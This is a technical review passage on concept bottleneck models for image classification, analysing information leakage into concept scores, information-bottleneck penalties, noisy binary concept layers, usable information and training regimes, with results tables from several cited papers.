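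A low NEC also leaves I(Y; Ĉ) unchanged. Each class may use only five scores, but training can pick whichever five happen to suit that class best. A model with 200 species can therefore have up to 1,000 non-zero weights across its 512 random scores. The limit makes each prediction easier to inspect and leaked information harder to use, but it does not remove that information from the scores.

### Withholding known factors and looking for them in the scores

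Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective rewards each score for containing its concept but never penalises it for containing anything else. To test this, they left some known factors out of the concept annotations and checked whether the scores contained them anyway.

The clearest case is MPI3D, a collection of images that vary in seven known ways. The label was the object's shape, and the annotated concepts were its colour, its size, the camera height and the background colour. Almudévar and colleagues withheld the object's horizontal position, then filtered the images so that this position and the four concepts together always determined the shape. They also withheld the vertical position, which was irrelevant to the label. They did the same with Shapes3D, a similar collection of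 rendered rooms, where the useful withheld factors were floor and wall colour. For natural images, they withheld part of the attribute list. On CUB, they took the concepts from 12 of the 27 attribute groups, chosen at random.

To measure leakage, they trained two probes to predict a withheld factor N. One took only the annotated concepts C as input, and the other took both C and the model's real-valued scores Z. The difference between their log losses estimates I(N; Z | C), and dividing it by H(N) gives the share of the uncertainty in N that the scores remove beyond what the concepts remove. The estimate can err in either direction because neither probe is perfect.

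They also proposed a penalty on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that score j has about the input beyond its own concept. They can't calculate this directly, so they penalize an upper bound that they can calculate. Each score is the encoder's output f_j(x) plus normal noise with variance 1. Each yes/no concept has a fixed target t_j, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty is the squared distance between f_j(x) and t_j. If the encoder matches every target exactly, two photographs with the same concepts get scores that differ only by noise.

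The penalty also limits how far the scores can exceed the annotations. A KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means, so if the label classifier receives the noisy scores,

$$I(Y;\hat C) - I(Y;C) \;\le\; I(X;\hat C\mid C) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[(f_j(x)-t_j)^2\big] \text{ nats}.$$

For example, if 50 scores typically miss their targets by 0.2, the excess is at most 1 nat. This bound depends on the noise, because without noise even a tiny miss could encode any amount of information.

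The table gives the results for MPI3D and CUB. "Withheld" measures how much of the uncertainty about the useful withheld factors the scores remove, on average. The two hard models round their scores before passing them to the label classifier. One predicts the concepts in sequence, and the other models how they vary together.

| Model | MPI3D, withheld | MPI3D, accuracy | CUB, withheld | CUB, accuracy |
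|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Soft CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard CBM, in sequence | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Hard CBM, joint | 24.3% | 24.2% | 3.6% | 73.5% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the soft CBM is nearly perfect at a task for which its annotated concepts are almost useless. Two very different methods, rounding the scores and penalising their extra information, both reduce label accuracy to between 24% and 25%, which is probably close to what the four concepts can support. All the models predicted those concepts with 100% accuracy, so concept accuracy did not distinguish them. The hard models' real-valued scores contain about as much withheld information as the soft CBM's. Their label accuracy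 is low because the label classifier uses the scores after rounding, while the probes measure them before rounding.

The scores also contained information about factors irrelevant to the label. The soft CBM's scores removed 7% of the uncertainty about vertical position on MPI3D and 21% of the uncertainty about camera orientation on Shapes3D. Even the weak penalty reduced both figures to zero.

The weak penalty's results on Shapes3D suggest that the leakage measure does not detect all leakage. The scores removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld colours, but accuracy was 100%, compared with about 30% for the hard models. The scores had probably leaked the shape itself. As with XOR, a shape that depends on several factors can reveal little about either colour separately. Measuring I(Y; Ĉ | C) would detect this leakage directly.

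On CUB, the models range only from 73.5% to 78.3%. One reason may be that Almudévar and colleagues use Koh and colleagues' annotations, which assign the same attributes to every photograph of a species. Twelve groups together contain about 50 attributes on average, enough to give most species a unique list. That list identifies the species, so the photograph adds no further information about the label. The set is close to complete, but only because the annotations come from the label.

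The gap on CUB is much wider with fewer attributes. With the 22 concepts Espinosa Zarlenga used, an independently trained CBM, whose label classifier is trained on the true concepts and so can't learn to exploit leaks, was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units beside the same 22 concepts was 73.3% accurate. Bad concept predictions don't explain the whole difference, because even with all 22 concepts corrected, the CBM was less accurate than the model with extra units was after only some corrections.

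### A few discovered concepts that match a black box

In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) come close to black-box accuracy with a small concept layer and no annotations. They start with a frozen image network and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's features as a few active units out of thousands. These units are the candidate concepts, and a black-box "teacher" trained on the same features guides the selection. Each round finds images where the current concepts poorly reproduce the teacher's output, identifies the regions that influence the teacher but not the concept model, and adds the unit that best explains the remaining error. An automated system then names the chosen units.

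The table shows how many concepts AnyBottle selected and how its accuracy differed from the teacher's, in percentage points. The last two columns are for a version whose units are only on or off.

| Data set | Classes | Real-valued concepts | Difference | On/off concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 90 | +0.1 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 89 | +0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 141 | −0.9 |
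| Mixed-20 | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 79 | −1.2 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 335 | +0.7 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 465 | −4.6 |

These results show that the selected scores are nearly sufficient for matching the teacher's accuracy, which is roughly what Yeh and colleagues defined as completeness. They don't show that I(X; Y | C) is small, because there is no C defined independently of the units. Each concept is whatever its unit responds to, and is named afterwards.

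For the same reason, the results can't rule out leakage. There is no fixed limit on how much information a non-negative real number can carry, so using one per concept doesn't bound leakage, as Stammer and colleagues say it does, although it is more restrictive than the long list of numbers some CBMs give each concept. Using few concepts isn't much protection either, because nine real numbers are enough to specify a teacher's probabilities for ten classes, and AnyBottle uses 34 on Imagenette. The units can also adapt to the task, because Stammer and colleagues fine-tune the autoencoder to preserve the teacher's output. Without that step, the shortfall on skin lesions was 12.4 points instead of 2.2.

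The on/off version is better evidence that the concepts themselves account for much of the performance. Its scores have no decimal places to carry extra information, yet it stays within about a point of the teacher on five of the six data sets. It often needs more concepts to do so, which suggests that the magnitudes of the real-valued scores carried useful information. But a unit can turn on for reasons that its name doesn't describe.

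One way to separate completeness from leakage is to have people who haven't seen the scores mark which named concepts appear in new pictures. If a classifier trained on their answers came close to the teacher, the named concepts would be nearly complete. If it fell well short, the units would be carrying more than their names describe. One unit on Imagenette is named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" but also responds to what look like chainsaw handles. Chainsaws are one of the ten classes, so a model could use this unit to recognise them, even though a person would mark the fuel nozzle as absent from those pictures.

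## Concept layers that are binary, noisy or compressed

A layer of k yes/no scores has at most 2^k patterns, so it can carry at most k bits of information. Telling 200 equally common species apart takes 7.64 bits, and eight scores have 256 patterns, enough to give each species its own. CUB has 112 concepts, so the number of concepts doesn't limit a model there.

Eight binary concepts would be enough to identify all 200 species only if each split the species nearly in half and the splits were nearly independent. Concepts that people can name split the species less evenly. Koh and colleagues kept attributes that occur in as few as 10 of the 200 species, and a concept that rare has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. Identifying every species would take at least 27 such concepts.

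CUB's list easily meets that requirement. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) replaced every predicted concept in a trained CBM with its annotated value, and the label classifier then identified the right species 99.8% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the annotations must carry at least 7.6 of the 7.64 bits.

Which distinctions the concepts draw matters more than how many concepts there are. If two sparrows share all 112 annotated values, the annotations can't separate them, but a single concept that always differs between them would be enough. The number of concepts can still matter in small layers. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a version of CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with only six concepts, which allows 64 patterns. The paper suggests that this is why models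 that give each concept a vector perform better on that dataset.

A single prediction may also need fewer concepts than the task as a whole. Stammer and colleagues keep AnyBottle's concepts in the order the selection procedure found them. In each training step, they switch off every concept after a random point in the list. The label classifier can then use the concepts one at a time and stop once the probability of one class passes a threshold, so easy pictures need fewer concepts than hard ones.

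### How much a noisy step must lose

The ordinary DPI allows a processing step to lose nothing. If the step adds noise, a strong data processing inequality can give a minimum loss. It relies on the contraction coefficient η, the largest fraction of divergence that can survive the step:

$$\eta = \sup_{P,Q} \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q')}{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)},$$

where P and Q are any two input distributions, and P′ and Q′ are the same distributions after the noise. Polyanskiy and Wu explain that the same coefficient limits the fraction of mutual information that survives.

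Suppose noise flips a hard score with probability δ, whatever the photograph shows. Then η = (1 − 2δ)², which is 0.64 at δ = 0.1. The table shows how flipping 10% of the scores affects three concepts of different strength, with divergences in nats.

| How often the score is 1 (class 1 / class 0) | KL before | KL after | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% / 49% | 0.00080 | 0.00051 | 0.64 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.832 | 0.502 | 0.60 |
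| 99% / 1% | 4.503 | 1.655 | 0.37 |

Only the weakest concept keeps as much as the coefficient allows. This fits Makur and Zheng's result that a lower limit on such coefficients is reached as the input divergence shrinks to zero. Strong concepts lose more because, after the noise, a score can be at most nine times as likely in one class as in the other, however reliable it was before.

Accuracy falls less steeply. Total variation is multiplied by exactly 1 − 2δ, or 0.8, so the best accuracy achievable from the middle concept drops from 80% to 74%.

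Real concept detectors rarely make both kinds of error equally often. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, prove a bound that covers unequal errors. It depends on how much the outputs for two different inputs overlap. Suppose a detector misses 30% of striped chests and reports a stripe on 2% of plain ones. The bound is then

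$$\eta \le 1 - \big(\sqrt{0.7\times 0.02}+\sqrt{0.3\times 0.98}\big)^2 \approx 0.56.$$

For equal error rates, the formula reduces to (1 − 2δ)².

### Redundant concepts protect one another

For k scores with independent noise, the general guarantee is much weaker. Polyanskiy and Wu's bound on the coefficient of the whole layer is

$$1-(1-\eta)^k.$$

If each concept has a 10% chance of being flipped, the bound is 0.64 for one concept, 0.87 for two and 0.994 for five. For 112 concepts, it is only about 10^(−50) below 1, so the loss it guarantees is negligible, though the actual loss may be larger.

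The guarantee weakens because the concepts might repeat the same information. Suppose five concepts are always present in one of two equally common classes and always absent in the other. One noisy concept carries 0.53 bits about the class, while a majority vote over all five noisy concepts is right 99.1% of the time and carries 0.93 bits.

Concepts that provide separate evidence get no such protection. Six of the 80%/20% concepts, independent within each class, have a combined divergence of 4.99 nats before the noise and 3.01 after it, so they still keep only 60%. A bound that holds for every layer has to allow for the redundant case, so it is not very informative for a layer whose concepts are mostly independent.

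Noise also raises the number of concepts a task needs. If a yes/no score has a 10% chance of being flipped, it can carry at most 0.53 bits, so identifying 200 species takes at least 15 concepts instead of eight. Zhou and colleagues derive a minimum number of units for networks whose on/off units all misfire at random. Their work continues research that John von Neumann began on circuits built from unreliable parts.

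Without noise, there is no such guarantee. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the coefficient becomes 1 in a network without randomness. A fixed function that gives two inputs different outputs loses nothing if those are the only inputs that occur. It may still lose a lot on real data. The midpoint threshold in the earlier example lost 43% of the divergence.

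### A trained encoder's mistakes are not random flips

A trained encoder's mistakes depend on the photograph, so an encoder with 90% concept accuracy differs from a device that flips 10% of the annotations at random. If a bird faces away, the encoder may get the chest, belly and throat wrong together, so a majority vote over redundant concepts offers less protection than it would if the mistakes were independent. If one species faces away more often than another, the mistakes themselves contain information about the species. The scores could then separate the two species better than the annotations do, which is impossible with random flips.

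Park and colleagues show how uneven the mistakes can be. They flipped each concept label in CUB's training data independently and with the same probability, then trained ordinary CBMs on the altered data.

| Training labels flipped | Average concept accuracy | Most affected concepts | Other concepts | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | – | – | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 66.5% | 99.0% | 50.4% |
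| 40% | 85.4% | 39.6% | 98.6% | 4.0% |

Park and colleagues define the most affected concepts as those whose accuracy fell by more than the average, and about 23% of the concepts belong to this group. That definition guarantees some gap between the groups, but not one this large. For 189 of the 200 species, including Le Conte's sparrow, the five concepts with the greatest influence on the label classifier were all in the most affected group.

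The concept layer accounts for only part of the drop in species accuracy. With 40% flips, supplying the correct value of every concept raised accuracy only to 53.1%, so the label classifier had also learned badly.

Flipped training labels need not lose information, unlike flipped scores. With 20% of labels flipped, an ideal encoder would output 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the correct probability of the concept. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6 recovers p, so no information would be lost. Flipped labels do harm because the encoder learns from limited data, and better training can reduce that harm. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* reports that CBMs with a different concept loss withstand the same kind of flipping much better, and that some are largely unaffected.

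### Hard and autoregressive CBMs

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues tried to make hard CBMs as accurate as soft ones. They used CUB and a set of hospital records, from which the model predicted an early warning score between 0 and 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". They considered both concept sets complete, so they blamed the hard models' lower accuracy on the encoder, which predicted each concept separately.

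Predicting each concept separately can produce unrealistic combinations when the model samples yes/no values from the predictions. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show either of two sparrow species that differ in ten concepts. Each of those concepts then has a probability of 0.5, so ten independent draws match one of the two species only 0.2% of the time. The other draws give combinations that neither species has, and these may never have appeared in the label classifier's training data.

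An autoregressive encoder draws the concepts in order and predicts each one from the photograph and the values already drawn:

$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x, c_1,\dots,c_{k-1}).$$

In the example, the first concept drawn determines the other nine, so every full draw describes a real species. The label classifier's average over many draws therefore splits evenly between the two sparrows, which is correct for that photograph.

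The table gives the main results. "All concepts" is the share of cases in which the model got every concept right, and λ is the weight of the concept loss.

| Model | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, label | CUB, all concepts | CUB, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
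| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Autoregression improved the hard model on every measure, with the largest gain in how often it predicted all of CUB's concepts correctly together. It also brought the hard model within a point of the best soft model on CUB. The soft model with λ = 0.01 classified the species correctly 82.1% of the time but almost never predicted all the concepts correctly.

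The comparison between hard and soft models is less controlled. On CUB, the hard models had a two-layer label classifier and trained for 150 or 200 epochs (passes through the data), while the soft ones had a linear label classifier and trained for 60. The plain hard model and the independent soft model train their encoders on the same objective, yet the hard one got all the concepts right far more often on CUB. Longer training is a more likely cause than drawing yes/no values, which can't affect the encoder's probabilities because it happens after the encoder has computed them.

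Nor does the limit of k bits apply to these models' final predictions. For a single concept with probability p, the label classifier's average output over many draws approaches

$$p\,f(1)+(1-p)\,f(0),$$

which reveals p whenever the two outputs differ. The prediction can therefore depend on the soft probability after all. The main protection against leakage is that the label classifier learns from the annotated concepts, as in independent training. A model that rounds each score once does face the k-bit limit, and a probe on the rounded scores can estimate how much information remains.

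### The information bottleneck objective

Almudévar and colleagues describe hard CBMs as an "ad-hoc Information Bottleneck". The original information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 2000, is a rule for choosing a summary Z of an input X. The best summary minimises

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term penalises all the information the summary keeps about the input, and the second rewards the information it keeps about the label. An ideal summary of a bird photograph would keep whatever identifies the species and discard background details such as the branch and the sky.

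Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, apply the idea to the concept layer. With Z now standing for the network's internal representation just before that layer, they set out to maximise

$$I(Z;\hat C)+I(\hat C;Y)-\beta\, I(X;\hat C).$$

β multiplies the penalty, so a larger β should mean more compression. If the network computes Z from the photograph without randomness, I(Z; Ĉ) equals I(X; Ĉ), and the formula simplifies to I(Ĉ; Y) + (1 − β) I(X; Ĉ). With β = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, the second term rewards information about the input instead of penalising it.

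The actual training objectives avoid this problem by using the ordinary loss for predicting the annotated concepts in place of the first term. Galliamov and colleagues minimise one of two quantities:

$$\text{estimator version:}\quad \text{label loss}+\text{concept loss}+\beta\,\hat I(X;\hat C)$$

$$\text{entropy version:}\quad \text{label loss}+(1-\beta)\big(\text{concept loss}-H(\hat C)\big)$$

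In both versions, each concept logit is a normal random variable whose mean and spread come from the network. The estimator version compares how likely a logit is given its own photograph with how likely it is given randomly chosen photographs. The entropy version rewards a wider spread, which means noisier logits.

They tested both on six families of CBM, by their own count. The data sets were CUB; AwA2, with 37,322 pictures of 50 animal species; and aPY, with about 15,000 pictures in 32 varied classes. The table gives label accuracy without the penalty and, in brackets, the change in percentage points with the estimator version. ProbCBM predicts a distribution for each concept. IntCEM represents concepts with vectors, and its training accounts for interventions.

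| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 65.0% (+0.5) | 85.3% (+0.3) | – |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% (+4.7) | 83.6% (−0.2) | – |
| Soft, joint | 70.8% (+1.8) | 87.6% (−0.2) | 79.7% (+6.3) |
| Soft, independent | 63.9% (+0.7) | 85.2% (+0.1) | 79.2% (+5.6) |
| ProbCBM | 71.8% (+1.6) | 88.0% (+0.3) | 86.3% (+0.5) |
| IntCEM | 75.9% (+1.4) | 88.4% (+0.2) | 86.9% (+0.8) |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% (+1.3) | 88.4% (−0.5) | 87.3% (+0.6) |
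| Black box | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |

Galliamov and colleagues say in their abstract that the penalised models "consistently outperform their vanilla counterparts". That holds for CUB but not for AwA2, where accuracy fell for three of the seven models with the estimator version and for four with the entropy version. Some of the gains on CUB are also too small to trust. In an appendix, the hard joint model with the estimator penalty has an accuracy of 64.7% instead of 65.5%, which is below that of the model without the penalty.

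The penalty had a clearer effect on leakage. One measure of leakage compares how well each score predicts the other concepts with how well the score's annotated concept predicts them. The penalty reduced this measure from 4.7 to 2.0 for the soft joint model on CUB.

### Why compression might raise accuracy

These gains don't contradict the DPI, which compares a set of scores with a processed version of the same scores. A penalised CBM isn't a processed version of the plain one, because training produces a different encoder. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the penalty could not increase the label information in the concept layer. But with 4,796 training pictures, about 24 per species, a plain encoder may learn accidental patterns, so a penalised one may carry more information about the species in new pictures.

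He and colleagues formalize this argument. They bound the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data, and show that the bound shrinks as noisy layers lose information. But a small gap doesn't imply good performance, because a useless network that ignores its input also has almost no gap.

Galliamov and colleagues give their own guarantee, which requires β to be below a threshold that depends on the amount of data. For CUB's training set and 95% confidence, that threshold is at most about 0.002. They used a β of 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover their experiments.

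Galliamov and colleagues' measurements suggest that the penalty helps training, but not necessarily by compressing. With the penalty, accuracy on CUB rose in both IntCEM and the soft joint CBM, even though the information that the scores contain about the input fell in IntCEM and rose in the soft joint CBM. They argue that the plain soft CBM "over-compresses" and discards useful features. If so, the penalised soft CBM did better because it compressed less.

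The strength of the penalty hardly mattered either. The soft joint model's accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% as β rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The six values tested don't include zero, so the results don't show whether the random noise in the logits helps without any penalty.

Much of the room for improvement came from short training. When Galliamov and colleagues trained the plain soft joint model for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, its accuracy on CUB rose from 70.8% to 79.5%. The information penalty added 1.8 to 1.9 points after the shorter training and 1.1 to 1.5 points after the longer training. Park and colleagues gained 4.7 points on CUB without an information penalty by using sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss barely changes when the weights shift slightly.

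The amount of data doesn't explain the whole pattern. The largest gains were on aPY, which has about 230 training pictures per class, nearly ten times as many as CUB. Only the two simplest models made those gains. IntCEM and the autoregressive model beat the black box on aPY without the penalty. An ideal black box can't do worse than a strict CBM with the same input, so the black box in this comparison was probably not well trained.

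The choice of tasks may also hide how much compression can reduce accuracy. CUB's annotations identify nearly every species, so pulling the scores towards them removes little that the label classifier needs. On MPI3D, where the annotated concepts reveal little about the label, Almudévar and colleagues' penalty reduced accuracy far more than on CUB. Galliamov and colleagues removed half of the concepts in one experiment but reported only leakage for it, so their results don't show whether the accuracy gains persist when the concept set is incomplete.

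## What the label classifier fails to extract

The last of the three parts of log loss is the label classifier's own error. It covers information that the concept scores contain but the prediction doesn't use, and it can cancel out everything the concept layer preserved.

### One bit that a logistic classifier can't use

Suppose a concept layer has two hard scores, a and b. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Together the scores determine the label, so they carry 1 bit of information about it.

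A logistic classifier, the standard linear classifier for two classes, computes the logit z = w₁a + w₂b + v and converts it to a probability. Write z₀₁ for the logit when a = 0 and b = 1, and so on. Because the logit is a weighted sum,

$$z_{00}+z_{11} = z_{01}+z_{10}.$$

With ℓ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ), the log loss is ℓ(z) when the label is 0 and ℓ(−z) when it is 1. Since ℓ is convex, its average is at least its value at the average argument:

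$$\tfrac14\big[\ell(z_{00})+\ell(z_{11})+\ell(-z_{01})+\ell(-z_{10})\big] \ge \ell\!\left(\frac{z_{00}+z_{11}-z_{01}-z_{10}}{4}\right) = \ell(0) = \ln 2.$$

ln 2 nats is 1 bit, the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the scores. The best logistic classifier therefore sets both weights to zero, answers 50% every time and recovers nothing. (Accuracy is more forgiving. Answering 1 unless both scores are 0 is right 75% of the time, but any weights that produce this rule have a log loss above 1 bit.)

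A third score for "exactly one of the two is present" would add no information, but it would let a logistic classifier bring the log loss arbitrarily close to zero. A small network with one hidden layer could do the same from the original two scores.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on what the predictor can do. Choose a predictive family V, meaning a set of allowed prediction rules, such as all logistic classifiers. A rule f reports label probabilities f[x] when it sees x, and f[∅] when it sees nothing. The family must also allow rules to ignore their input. Then

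$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big],$$

$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid X).$$

This last quantity is the usable information, or V-information. It is the amount by which the lowest log loss achievable in the family falls when the rules can use X. If the family contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. The XOR scores have 1 bit of mutual information with the label but no usable information for logistic classifiers.

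Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with any label. But an ordinary language-processing program can use almost none of that information until somebody decrypts the message. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The inequality still holds for mutual information. Usable information can increase because decrypting the message and then applying a rule from V amounts to applying a new rule to the encrypted text, and that rule may not be in V.

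A logistic classifier can report any fixed probability, so its usable information can't exceed I(Y; Ĉ). For such a family, the label classifier's own error splits in two:

$$\text{own error} = \underbrace{I(Y;\hat C)-I_V(\hat C\to Y)}_{\text{family too simple}} + \underbrace{\text{log loss}-H_V(Y\mid\hat C)}_{\text{imperfect fit}}.$$

In the XOR case, all of the best logistic classifier's error comes from the first part. The earlier classifier, which used only one of two independent scores, had an error of 0.126 nats. All of that error came from the second part, because a logistic classifier with the right weights would have used both scores.

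### Why a concept layer can help a sparse classifier

CBM designers usually restrict the label classifier on purpose. Knab and colleagues found that linear layers are by far the most popular choice, and that small neural networks may perform better but are harder to interpret. In a linear classifier, each concept contributes its score times its weight, so a person can list the contributions and add them up. Sparse weights shorten the list, and *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) penalises the weights so that each class keeps only 25 to 35 non-zero ones.

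A linear concept layer can't give an unrestricted linear classifier more usable information, because any weighted sum of the concept scores is also a weighted sum of the image features. But it can help a sparse classifier. One concept score may combine a thousand features, so a classifier with 30 weights on concept scores can compute sums that would need far more than 30 weights on the features.

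*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. The model has one concept layer for broad categories such as "dog" and another for specific classes such as "Tibetan mastiff". The table gives accuracy on the specific classes.

| Data set | Features, dense | Features, sparse | Concept scores, dense | Concept scores, sparse |
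|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Places365 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| CUB | 76.7% | 76.0% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

With a dense classifier, the features do slightly better than the concept scores on all four data sets, as one would expect if the concept layer loses a little information. Making the classifier sparse lowers accuracy by 10 to 12 points for the features on CIFAR-100 and Places365, but by only about half a point for the concept scores.

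The two-level design alone doesn't explain the difference. When Xie and colleagues gave a sparse classifier on the features the same two levels of labels, it reached 58.6% on CIFAR-100 and 40.4% on Places365. The older label-free CBM, with a single concept layer, reached 65.1% and 43.7%. But on CUB and ImageNet, the label-free CBM did worse than sparse classifiers on the features, probably because the image networks for those two data sets had already learned the same classes.

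### Learning from a limited number of examples

Processing can help even when the family contains the ideal rule, because the classifier has to learn that rule from data. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) studies two equally common classes with normally distributed features. Its classifier estimates each class's mean from N examples and assigns a new case to the nearer mean. With enough examples, it becomes the best possible classifier.

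For d features with variance 1 and class means 2 apart, its accuracy is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac1N\big(1+\frac d2\big)+\frac{d}{4N^2}}}\right).$$

The best possible accuracy here is 84.1%. With 1,000 features and 50 examples per class, the formula gives an accuracy of 61.8%. If a projection reduces the data to 100 features and keeps the whole difference between the means, the best possible accuracy stays at 84.1%, but the formula gives 75.9%. Turgeman and Tirer show that such a projection exists and that unlabelled examples are enough to learn it.

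Concept annotations could guide a CBM to a similar reduction. Koh and colleagues analysed a linear case in which d inputs determine k concepts and the concepts determine the label, each with some noise. As the amount of data grows, the ratio of the independent CBM's excess error to that of a direct regression is at most

$$\frac{\frac kd\,\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2},$$

where σ²_Y and σ²_C are the noise variances of the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise, the ratio is at most 0.1. The result assumes that the concepts are complete. On their knee x-rays, a sequential CBM with a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network with all of it. On birds, the ordinary network was more accurate than the sequential CBM whatever the amount of data.

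### Learning from annotations, predicting from scores

Independent training adds another source of error, because the annotated concepts are all 0 or 1 and the encoder's scores are not.

Suppose an annotated concept is present in 99% of class 1 and 1% of class 0, and the classes are equally common. A logistic classifier trained on the annotations learns to answer 99% or 1%. Now the encoder gives a photograph a concept probability of 0.8. If that probability is correct and the score has no leakage, the probability of class 1 is

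$$0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.01 = 79.4\%.$$

The logistic classifier interpolates between logits instead of probabilities, so it predicts a probability of 94.0%. On photographs like this one, the mistake raises the expected log loss by 0.12 nats. A classifier trained sequentially can learn to correct it. Havasi and colleagues' method, which averages the classifier's predictions over yes/no draws of the concepts, gives the correct 79.4% without retraining.

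With several concepts, the mismatch can also change which class the classifier predicts. Suppose belly stripes separate two species perfectly in the annotations, but the images given to the encoder rarely show the belly. Independent training still gives belly stripes a large weight, whereas sequential training shifts weight towards concepts that the encoder predicts well.

The effect on performance varies. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training tends to perform worse because of this mismatch. But in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), independent training did about as well as joint training.

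### The 2020 results and what followed

The mismatch did little harm in Koh and colleagues' original experiments. The x-ray column gives the typical error on the 0-to-3 arthritis scale.

| Model | X-ray error | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 83.8% |

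Independent training was about equal to sequential training on birds and slightly worse on x-rays, where the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten x-ray concepts with annotated values, the independent model became the best of the three, because its label classifier had been trained on annotated values.

Joint training gained about four points on birds, but it also changes the encoder, so the concept scores may contain more information about the species. The last row shows that concept annotations can help even a network without a bottleneck.

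Another example of usable information comes from the joint bird model, where giving the label classifier probabilities instead of logits lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.6%. The conversion loses no information, but Koh and colleagues suspect it makes the model harder to train.

Later work suggests that joint training gets some of its accuracy by putting extra label information into the scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained CBMs with a single concept and compared them with a classifier given that concept's annotated value. The independent and sequential models did about as well as this classifier, while the joint model did better.

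Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they corrupted the training labels of AwA2, the animal data set. With 40% noise, the joint model's label accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%, while the independent model's fell from 86.5% to 41.9%. But the joint model's concept accuracy dropped to 57.4%, compared with 75.3% for the independent model.

Sequential training can also exploit leakage, as it did in the odd/even test. In another toy experiment, with three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues got 74.5% label accuracy from the true concepts and 95.9% from the encoder's soft scores. When a label classifier is trained independently, any leaked information it hasn't learned to use counts towards its error, so reducing that error isn't always desirable.

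### Training the last step with an opaque teacher

Tapli and colleagues try to reduce the label classifier's error by training it to imitate a more accurate teacher. They first train the non-linear concept encoder to match its concept targets. Separately, they train the teacher, a linear classifier that predicts the label directly from the image features. Finally, they train a sparse linear label classifier on the concept scores by minimising

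$$\alpha\,\big[\text{label loss}+\text{sparsity penalty}\big]+\beta\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{label classifier}\big),$$

where T softens both sets of probabilities. A label names only one class, but the teacher's probabilities also indicate which other classes a picture resembles. The label classifier therefore learns more from each example.
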